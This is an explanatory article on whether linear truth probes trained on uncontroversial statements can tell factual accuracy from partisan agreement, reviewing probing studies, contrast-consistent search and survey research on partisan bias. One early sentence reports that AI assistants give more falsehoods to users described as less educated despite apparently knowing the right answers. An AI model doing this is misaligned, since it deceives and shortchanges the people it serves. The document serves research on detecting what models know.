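# Do truth probes in language models conflate factual accuracy with partisan agreement?

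## What is a truth probe, and what was it trained on?

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence, and scores the sentence as true or false. For example, a probe might score the sentence "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" as "92% true". The score is invented, but the sentence comes from *Persona Perspectives*, where Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) chose it as an example of a claim they expected American liberals and conservatives to disagree about.

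The 92% could have several explanations. The model may have absorbed evidence of fraud, which the probe has picked up. Or many people may hold the belief, much of the training text may assert it, or the prompt may have put the model into a conservative voice. For "Paris is in France", nobody needs to choose among these explanations because they all lead to the same answer. A contested claim is a statement that supporters of opposing political parties tend to judge differently, whether or not the evidence settles it. For such a claim, the explanations can lead to different answers even though the number is the same.

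Researchers look inside language models for latent knowledge, which is information a model encodes but may not report in its outputs. Those working on "eliciting latent knowledge" hope to read it out reliably. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite the finding that AI assistants produce more falsehoods when the prompt describes a less educated user, which suggests that the assistants had the right answers but did not give them.

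### Activations, layers and word positions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn, each layer using the output of the one before, and the model predicts the next token from the final layer's output. The vectors that the layers produce are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available Meta model that many probing studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors holds 4,096 numbers. A twelve-token sentence therefore produces 384 vectors, one for each token at each layer.

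A probe normally uses just one of them. Most researchers take the last position, often the full stop, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the final position can therefore draw on everything before it. Researchers also choose which layer to use, and results can depend on that choice.

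### The linear probe

Most truth probes are linear, which means that they fit in one line:

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here x is the statement and h(x) is the activation vector that the model computes for it. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h(x), and the dot product w · h(x) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The constant b shifts the cut-off. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of about 2.44 gives 92%.

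Researchers fit the probe's only learned parameters, w and b, to statements labeled true or false, without changing the language model. The vector w is the truth direction in activation space, along which the probe separates true statements from false ones. (Many researchers subtract the average activation first and then leave out b.) If the probe is well calibrated, about 92 in 100 sentences that score 92% are true, provided they are like those in the training set. The calculation doesn't guarantee the same rate for other kinds of sentences.

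There are two common ways to get w. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the training labels most probable. The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean probe, needs no search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how the results can differ. The model encodes truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated property, such as the sentence's formality, along (1, 1). A statement's activation is then t·(1, 0) + s·(1, 1), where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s varies widely around zero. The average activations for true and false statements differ by (2, 0), so the mass-mean probe points exactly along the truth axis, but its scores vary with s and it misclassifies some statements. Logistic regression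 finds a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels s and classifies every statement correctly but points 45 degrees away from the truth axis. The more accurate probe can therefore have the worse direction, which matters when someone wants to push the model's activations along it. For test data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add a correction to the mass-mean probe, based on the covariance of the activations, that lets it cancel such interference too.

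Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements above true ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was close to 0, but by the middle layers the probes worked on the negated statements. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect value doesn't show whether a given sentence should get a 92% or a 55% chance of being true.

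Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe, with its thousands of adjustable weights, could produce a direction that the model itself lacks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.50 and the mass-mean probe 0.58, compared with 1.0 for both on the real model. The direction therefore comes from the model's training, though this test doesn't establish what it represents.

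### A precursor

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts), trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asking it whether a sentence was true gave an average accuracy of about 54%.

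Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that an internal record of truth would help a model predict the next token, because a correction often follows a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth", while more astronomy follows a true one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later built a one-layer toy model that develops such a record when trained on data where true statements occur alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The model memorised individual facts first and only much later came to separate true from false linearly.

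Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*. The classifier may have learned a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

### The founding study

Marks and Tegmark studied that problem in three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote several sets of statements from fixed templates and took messier sets from earlier work.

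| Kind of statement | Example | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | Template |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False | Template |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True | Template |
| Number comparisons | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False | Template |
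| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | True | Borrowed |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | True | Borrowed |
| Factual recall | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | True | Borrowed |

They also negated the city statements and joined pairs of them with "and" or "or".

To decide where in the model to probe, they first ran the model on a prompt that ended by placing Toronto in Canada and saved the activations. They then ran it again with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapping in the saved activations one at a time to see whether the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. The answer moved when they swapped activations over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, or where the model directly forms its answer. The probes use the activations over the end of the statement and its full stop, taken from layer 15 in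 the 13-billion-parameter model.

Marks and Tegmark then tested transfer, which is a probe's accuracy on kinds of statement that were not in its training data. Transfer was generally high for the two larger models. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, whichever fitting method was used. A comparison such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" has no obvious surface feature in common with a Spanish translation. Including opposites in the training set improved transfer. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that some features correlate with truth in one half of such a set and with falsehood in the other. For instance, Paris and France are closely associated, and this association goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

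A direction can sort statements well and still play no part in what the model does. So Marks and Tegmark intervened. They showed the model two Spanish translations with correct verdicts, then a third without one, and added the probe's direction to the activations over the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true. With D for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answer, the effect on false statements is

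(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Zero means that the shift did nothing. One means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. The calculation for true statements is the mirror image. Some of the results:

| Training set and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
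|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction computed from statements about cities nearly reversed the model's true-or-false outputs on Spanish vocabulary. In the smaller of the two models, it was far more effective at reversing them than the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classify statements about equally well.

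Later work has narrowed these claims. Bao and colleagues found no consistent truth direction in weaker models, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that probe directions from different tasks are close to perpendicular. Poulis and colleagues report that the direction shifts with the layer, the type of task and whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that broadly general directions coexist with narrow ones specific to a single domain.

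### Truth or merely probable text

The lower half of the second table concerns a rival explanation, that a "truth direction" might only track how probable the wording is. Language models learn to predict text, and true sentences tend to be more probable than false ones. Azaria and Mitchell already had some evidence against this explanation. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates" (roughly 5 in 10 million against 3 in 100 billion), but their classifier scored the first sentence at 0.03 and the second at 0.62. However, they had few examples, and sentence length and rare words distort such comparisons.

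Marks and Tegmark tested more thoroughly whether truth probes detect only how probable a text is. They collected 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell the two apart. In their own statements, the correlation between truth and text probability is 0.85 for plain city statements and 0.95 for plain translations. For the negated versions it is −0.63 and −0.89, since "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". If truth probes detected only probability, the two kinds of probe should behave alike, but they did not. The probability probes did well on plain translations and worse than chance on sets where probability and truth are negatively correlated.

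That is good evidence, with two reservations. First, Marks and Tegmark ran their interventions only on plain translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide. The mass-mean direction for probable text also moved the model's answers there, by 0.70 in one case, and they could not fully explain why. The case against the probability explanation therefore rests much more on the classification results than on the interventions. Second, the test rules out only the probability of a sentence as a string of words. A direction that tracked what the training text asserts about Paris would also mark "Paris is not in France" as false, so it would pass the test.

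### What the statements leave out

Marks and Tegmark wanted simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements because a probe's failure on a hard or unclear one could mean either that the model has no representation of truth or that it hasn't learned the answer. They therefore kept to facts that the models had very likely learned. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted words that could reasonably be translated in more than one way. He and Tegmark kept only the borrowed common claims on which the human labellers had agreed.

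Azaria and Mitchell had done much the same, removing 48 scientific facts because at least one of two annotators questioned them. More recently, Kozlowski and colleagues did the same kind of filtering when they built a set of 9,192 true and false statements from Wikipedia articles. They used a language model to screen out articles on politically or socially controversial subjects. Most of the statements were for training, and the rest were held back for testing.

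This is sensible training material for a probe, but it almost inevitably leaves out contested claims. It also leaves out value claims (statements about what is good or what should be done, which evidence alone cannot settle), forecasts, and questions on which specialists disagree. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that because truth and agreement coincide in their data, they cannot tell a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed".

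The sample statements still include at least one disputed item, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine," which is labelled TRUE. Russia has held Sevastopol since 2014 and claims it as its own. The template called for large cities in widely recognised countries, and the label follows the border that most governments accept.

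## Which contested political claims have a right answer?

Few political claims can be judged by a standard as widely accepted as the border used to label the Sevastopol claim. Some have no standard, and others have several that lead to different labels.

Contested political claims fall into four kinds: claims that evidence has settled but the parties still disagree about, empirical claims that research hasn't resolved, value claims, and compound claims that join a factual statement to a value judgement. In the table, a claim is left-coded if American Democrats are more likely than Republicans to agree with it, and right-coded if Republicans are more likely to agree.

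| Kind | Left-coded example | Right-coded example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, true | Human activity has warmed the climate. | Coal power kills more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. |
| Settled, false | Rent control has improved the supply of affordable housing in New York. | Fraud changed the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. |
| Unsettled | A modest rise in the minimum wage costs almost no jobs. | The death penalty deters murder. |
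| Value claim | The government should guarantee health care to everyone. | Abortion is morally wrong. |
| Compound | Rent control has improved the supply of affordable housing, and every city should adopt it. | Fraud changed the outcome of the 2020 election, and Congress should have rejected the result. |

### Checking the examples

Two of the settled claims go against positions common on the right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Eight prominent conservatives, including former senators and federal judges, reviewed 64 court cases that Donald Trump and his supporters brought over the 2020 election. They reported in 2022 that they had found no fraud large enough to change the result in any state.

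The other two go against positions common on the left. In a 2012 survey of leading economists, 81% disagreed and 2% agreed that limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York and San Francisco. Democrats have long been warier of nuclear power than Republicans. A 2021 assessment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre put the death rate from severe accidents at modern Western nuclear plants far below the rate for any fossil fuel, even without counting deaths from coal smoke.

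The claim that genetically modified food is less safe to eat than other food isn't contested in the sense used here, though it might look like another left-coded error. The US National Academies found no good evidence for it in 2016, but the Pew Research Center found in the same year that Democrats and Republicans held similar views about the food's health risks. Whether the parties divide on a claim needs to be checked in a survey.

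The two unsettled examples are unsettled for different reasons. In 2012, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed decades of research on the death penalty and concluded that the studies could not show whether it lowers the murder rate, raises it or leaves it unchanged. There is plenty of usable research on the minimum wage, but specialists interpret it differently. When the same panel of economists considered a federal minimum of $9 an hour in 2013, 34% agreed that it would make jobs noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find, and 32% disagreed.

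Partisanship affects even how people tell facts from values. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes a 2018 Pew study in which Republicans and Democrats sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points over whether a statement was a fact or an opinion. People were more likely to call a statement a fact if they agreed with it. A researcher who asks volunteers to sort claims into the four kinds should therefore recruit from both parties.

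Compounds can mislead because evidence settles only some of them. "A and B" is false whenever A is false, whatever one thinks of B. Both compounds in the table are false for this reason. If the factual half is true, as in "human activity has warmed the climate, and the government should tax carbon", the answer depends on the judgement. In many compounds, the judgement is a single, easily missed word, such as "reckless" in "reckless spending raised the national debt". The fraud sentence from Kozlowski and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, since people can disagree about how much fraud is "massive".

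Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, point out that almost any factual question can become political, as climate change did, and that a political question can stop being controversial. They used a language model to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. The topics include animal rights, the death penalty and taxation, where facts and values are hard to separate. The labels record which way each statement leans, not whether it is true.

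### Measuring evidence, consensus, agreement and slant

Researchers can find evidence in official statistics and in systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. What a statistic measures depends on its definition. The official American unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so someone who insists that the "real" rate is higher may be disputing the definition rather than the count. Researchers must also decide how close an estimate has to be to count as correct. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) asked Americans to estimate economic figures. For open-ended questions, its main scoring rule set the range of correct answers so that about a third of responses fell inside it, and other rules gave similar results. Systematic reviews can be unreliable if the studies they gather are flawed, and the answer may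 still be unknown, as with the death penalty.

Surveys of specialists measure expert consensus. The panel of economists in the examples belongs to the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school, which asks several dozen economists at leading American universities whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. The results are easy to use, but they depend on who sits on the panel and on the exact wording. The rent control statement, for instance, combined the amount and quality of affordable housing in one claim. Specialists also have political views, and a survey can't easily separate their reading of the evidence from their values, especially if the statement is about policy. When specialists agree because the evidence is strong, measuring consensus is nearly the same as measuring the evidence.

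Researchers measure partisan agreement with opinion surveys, usually by subtracting the percentage of Republicans who endorse a claim from the percentage of Democrats who do. In the 2016 round of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, 53% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans gave the correct answer about the cause of global warming, a gap of 31 points. On whether warming is happening at all, the figures were 90% and 68%, a gap of 23 points even though most people in both parties agreed. Researchers can't tell from the gap alone which side of a question the typical Republican is on, so it is best to report both percentages.

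Textual slant is the hardest of the four to measure. In principle, a researcher can search the training text for passages on a claim and compare how many assert it with how many deny it. Most companies don't publish their training text, but Fulay and colleagues used the Pythia models partly because their training data is open to inspection. Even when the text is available, a simple search can't distinguish passages that assert a claim from those that only mention it. An article debunking a claim of election fraud may repeat it a dozen times. A person or another language model has to judge what each passage asserts, and that judgement can be slanted too. It is also unclear how to count copies of the same article, or whether a model learns as much from a forum post as from an encyclopedia entry.

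Fact-checkers publish political claims with verdicts attached, which makes them a convenient source of training data, but they don't choose the claims at random. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, looks for statements that would make a typical listener wonder whether they are true. Dull, accurate statements rarely qualify, and editors may find one party's statements more suspicious than the other's, with or without good reason. A probe trained on such a collection could learn to recognize the speaker's party and appear to have learned something about truth. As an invented example, suppose a collection has 100 statements from Republicans, 70 of them false, and 100 from Democrats, 40 of them false. A classifier that knows only the speaker's party, and calls every Republican statement false and every Democratic one true, would be right 130 times out of 200, or 65%.

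### Paying people for correct answers

People may not believe the answers they give in opinion surveys. Two sets of experiments tested this by paying participants for correct answers.

Prior and colleagues surveyed national samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Each survey had five questions about figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Randomly chosen respondents received $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, another group instead read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it hard to look up answers.

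An error was congenial if it flattered the respondent's own party. With Bush in office, a Republican who put unemployment too low made a congenial error, while a Democrat who gave the same answer made an uncongenial one. Partisan bias was the difference between the two:

bias = % of answers that were congenial errors − % that were uncongenial errors.

Without payment this came to 39.6 − 28.1 = 11.5 points. With payment it was 34.8 − 28.7 = 6.1 points.

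Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, instead measured the gap by putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the average Democratic answer from the average Republican one. Their questions covered the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A correct answer earned a lottery entry worth about 17 cents in their first experiment and a fixed sum between 10 cents and $1 in their second. Bullock and Lenz (2019) present both teams' results in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*.

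| Experiment | What it measured | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, both surveys | Congenial minus uncongenial errors | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 only | Congenial minus uncongenial errors | 9.9 points | 3.8 points (3.4 with the appeal) |
| Bullock and colleagues, lottery | Gap between average answers | 12% of the scale | 5% of the scale |
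| Bullock and colleagues, direct payment | Gap between average answers | 15% of the scale | 6% of the scale |

Small payments removed about half of the measured partisanship, and at $1 an answer the partisan gap in the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues fell by 80%. The estimates are rough. The 5.4-point fall across the two surveys by Prior and colleagues has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice as large.

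Partisan bias was somewhat higher among the half of respondents in 2008 who saw questions that mentioned President Bush by name. Payments and appeals reduced bias about half as much in this group, though chance could explain that difference. Without payments or appeals, people who knew a lot about politics were the most biased. With either incentive, their extra bias disappeared.

### What did the payments change?

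Partisans may know the right answer and give the wrong one to support their side, which political scientists call cheerleading. Bullock and Lenz argue that payment alone can't establish this, because money could also reduce congenial inference by making people think harder. In congenial inference, someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate, for example, has to work out an answer on the spot and may recall mostly the facts that suit their party. A third possibility involves no biased motive. A Republican who knows nothing about inflation under Ronald Reagan, except that Reagan was a Republican, may honestly guess that it fell.

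Ignorance clearly plays a large part. In one experiment by Bullock and colleagues, people chose "don't know" for only 15% of answers when it earned them nothing, but for 46% when they could earn a little for "don't know" and more for a correct answer. Many of the confident partisan answers in an ordinary survey must therefore come from people who would admit they don't know if money were at stake.

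The 2008 results from Prior and colleagues also fit poorly with the idea of hidden knowledge. The appeal for accuracy cut partisan bias by about two-thirds, but the share of correct answers rose only from 33.2% to 33.5%. Bias fell because people made fewer errors in their party's favour and more in the other direction.

The clearest case of cheerleading comes from an experiment that Bullock and Lenz recount. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which had more people in it. Trump's crowd was smaller, but 15% of Trump voters and 2% of Clinton voters chose it. Respondents could see both pictures and had nothing to recall or work out, so it is hard to explain the difference as honest error.

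Other beliefs barely change when people are rewarded for rejecting them. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tested political rumours, including the false one that Obama is a Muslim. Bullock and Lenz report that 44% of Republicans endorsed it in an ordinary survey, and 42% still did when rejecting it would have let them finish five minutes early. Five minutes may be too small a reward, but 17 cents was enough to shift answers about the economy. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters "limited and ambiguous". They add that partisans often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that don't change. If so, a person can give up one claim for money and remain just as partisan.

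More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect than in the 2015 experiments. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a test in which political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct economic predictions, which nobody could look up. He found no evidence that they had been exaggerating. Across 44 American studies, treatments meant to discourage partisan answers reduced the average partisan gap from about 19% of the scale to about 14%.

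On any of these interpretations, people who aren't paid for accuracy answer factual questions with a mix of what they believe and what their side would like to be true. The mix varies with the topic, the wording and how much the person knows. A researcher who compares a probe's outputs with an ordinary opinion survey is therefore comparing them with this mix. Much of the text that language models learn from probably contains the same mix, since people who write about politics online usually aren't paid to be accurate.

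### What a probe would report under each standard

The table shows four hypothetical probes, each of which follows one standard perfectly. The agreement probe follows Democrats; for one that follows Republicans, "high" and "low" would be swapped in its column. We also assume that the training text asserts the Democratic position more often on every topic, so the last two columns match. Only text with a different slant could separate those two probes.

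A linear probe also gives a number for value claims, even when there is no evidence to compare it with, although some newer probes can output "neither". Under these assumptions, all four probes give the same reading for the claims about warming and election fraud. The claims about rent control and coal are more useful because the evidence on them differs from the Democratic position.

| Claim | Evidence | Expert consensus | Agreement among Democrats | Left-slanted text |
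|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, true, left-coded (warming) | High | High | High | High |
| Settled, false, left-coded (rent control) | Low | Low | High | High |
| Settled, true, right-coded (coal and nuclear) | High | High | Low | Low |
| Settled, false, right-coded (election fraud) | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Unsettled, left-coded (minimum wage) | Near 50% | Near 50% if specialists are split | High | High |
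| Unsettled, right-coded (death penalty) | Near 50% | Near 50% if specialists are split | Low | Low |
| Value claim, left-coded (health care) | No correct reading | No correct reading | High | High |
| Value claim, right-coded (abortion) | No correct reading | No correct reading | Low | Low |
| Compound with a false fact, left-coded (rent control for every city) | Low | Low | High | High |
| Compound with a false fact, right-coded (rejecting the 2020 result) | Low | Low | Low | Low |
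| Compound with a true fact, left-coded (warming and a carbon tax) | No correct reading | No correct reading | High | High |

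## Why can't uncontroversial facts separate truth from agreement?

Suppose Democrats endorse every true statement in a training set and reject every false one. This holds for statements about Paris and France, Spanish vocabulary and nearly everything else researchers have used to train truth probes. A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks agreement among Democrats then give every training statement the same score, so they have the same training loss, the error that fitting minimizes. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and adding a million more statements of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

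Testing the probe on new uncontroversial topics doesn't show whether it tracks truth or agreement. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations, which rules out a feature that correlates with truth in only one of those topics. But agreement correlates with truth in both, so a probe that tracks agreement could transfer too.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare truth probes to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may learn to tell grass from sand, and then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. The remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand, but truth probes are harder to fix this way because someone has to label each new statement correctly, and people can label a statement with confidence mostly when nobody disputes it. Levinstein and Herrmann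 consider some statements too debatable to label, such as the claim that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour would increase unemployment. The remaining statements fit many properties other than truth, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community".

Labelling errors can make truth even harder to separate from agreement. If the labels contain a popular mistake, a probe that tracks common belief will fit them better than one that tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found a possible example in Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, which include the statement that humans have five senses.

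The restriction holds for the usual training sets, but it isn't absolute. The claims about rent control and coal power in the previous section have labels that rest on evidence, and the parties still divide over them. Claims like these can separate truth from agreement, but the usual training sets contain almost none.

### A probe with two features

A small example shows what happens to such a claim. Give each statement a truth value t, which is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and an agreement value a, which is +1 if Democrats endorse it and −1 if they reject it. Suppose that the model encodes the two on separate axes, so that the activation is

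h = (t, s·a).

The number s is the scale of agreement relative to truth. If s is 2, agreement moves the activation twice as far as truth does. Leaving out the constant b, the probe's score is

score = w_t·t + w_a·s·a.

Throughout training, t = a, so every true statement scores w_t + s·w_a and every false one scores the negative of that total. The training loss depends only on this total, and many pairs of weights give the same total. The table shows three pairs for s = 2, each with a total of 4.

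| Probe | w_t | w_a | Sum of squared weights | True statement in training | True claim that Democrats reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) |
| Agreement only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 (98%) | −4 (2%) |
| Smallest weights | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 (98%) | −2.4 (8%) |

Researchers usually fit a probe with regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. All three probes have the same training loss, so the penalty determines which one is chosen, and the third has the lowest. Its weights are proportional to the scales of the features because the same weight adds more to the score on a larger feature. The mass-mean probe has the same direction without any penalty. Its direction is the difference between the average activation for true statements, (1, s), and the average for false ones, (−1, −s), which is (2, 2s).

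If the truth and agreement features have the same scale, their weights are equal, and a true claim that Democrats reject scores 0, a reading of 50%. If agreement has twice the scale, the claim scores 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4, a reading of about 8%. Scale affects both the weight and the activation, so doubling a feature's scale quadruples its influence on the score. A false claim that Democrats endorse, such as the one about rent control, scores +2.4, a reading of about 92%. Yet this probe classifies every uncontroversial statement correctly, including those not in its training data.

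### Doing without labels

If the labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had a related motive. A model that imitates human text may repeat human errors, and people can't supply correct labels for questions they can't answer themselves. Burns and colleagues therefore used a fact about logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, has four steps:

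1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No", so that the probe has less chance of simply detecting the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe that makes the following loss, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible.

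loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻ is its probability that the "No" version is true. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by always giving 50%, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one probability is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final reading for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

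Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after correcting for their bias towards one answer or the other, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment was more accurate, so a CCS probe can never score below 50%.

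Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to meet these conditions. Agreement among Democrats seems to meet them too, because people who endorse a claim generally reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection in general form. For any statement x and any property P, such as "commonly believed", the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is 1.

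Their formula is slightly wrong, since CCS applies one probe to both answers. On a question that most people get wrong, neither answer is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that combined property would reject both, which CCS penalizes. But CCS would not penalize a probe for common belief alone, as long as a majority takes one side of every question.

### Why any yes-or-no property can pass

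Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the conditions hardly narrow things down at all. Take any property of the questions that is either present or absent, and let h(q) be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" version of question q a probability of h(q) and the "No" version a probability of 1 − h(q). The two terms of the loss are then

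[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0.

The second line holds because one of the two numbers is always 0. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss than this one, and its final reading is exactly h(q). This is Theorem 1. The property could be "the correct answer is yes", "most Democrats would answer yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, shows how to turn any probe into another with the same loss and any chosen set of answers.

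These results show only what is mathematically possible. A linear probe can detect the number of letters in a question only if the activations encode it along some direction, and a sigmoid's output gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The theorems also don't establish which probe the fitting procedure will find. Farquhar and colleagues expected it to find the probe for the most prominent feature.

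Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why prominence matters. Take any direction in activation space, and let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along it. Once step 3 has set both averages to zero,

variance of (X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large if the activations lie far from zero, which allows confident probabilities. The last term adds to the total if X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which makes the probabilities consistent. A direction along which the paired activations differ a lot will therefore tend to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents. Scale decides the outcome here much as it did in the example with two features.

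Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using logical consistency. The two methods agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which suggests that the consistency condition contributes little to CCS's results.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then added distracting features to the text to see whether the probes would pick them up. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and two versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. For each method they trained 50 probes from different random starting points.

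The simplest test was to classify film reviews as positive or negative when each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and a substantial number of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert everyone agrees with, gave the review, and added a randomly chosen opinion such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's sentiment. In the version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

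Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers. But that doesn't mean labelled probes will work on contested claims. Alice's random opinions were wrong about half the time, and the labels on those examples let the probe learn to follow the correct answer instead of her opinion. A training set of uncontroversial facts has no examples where truth and agreement differ.

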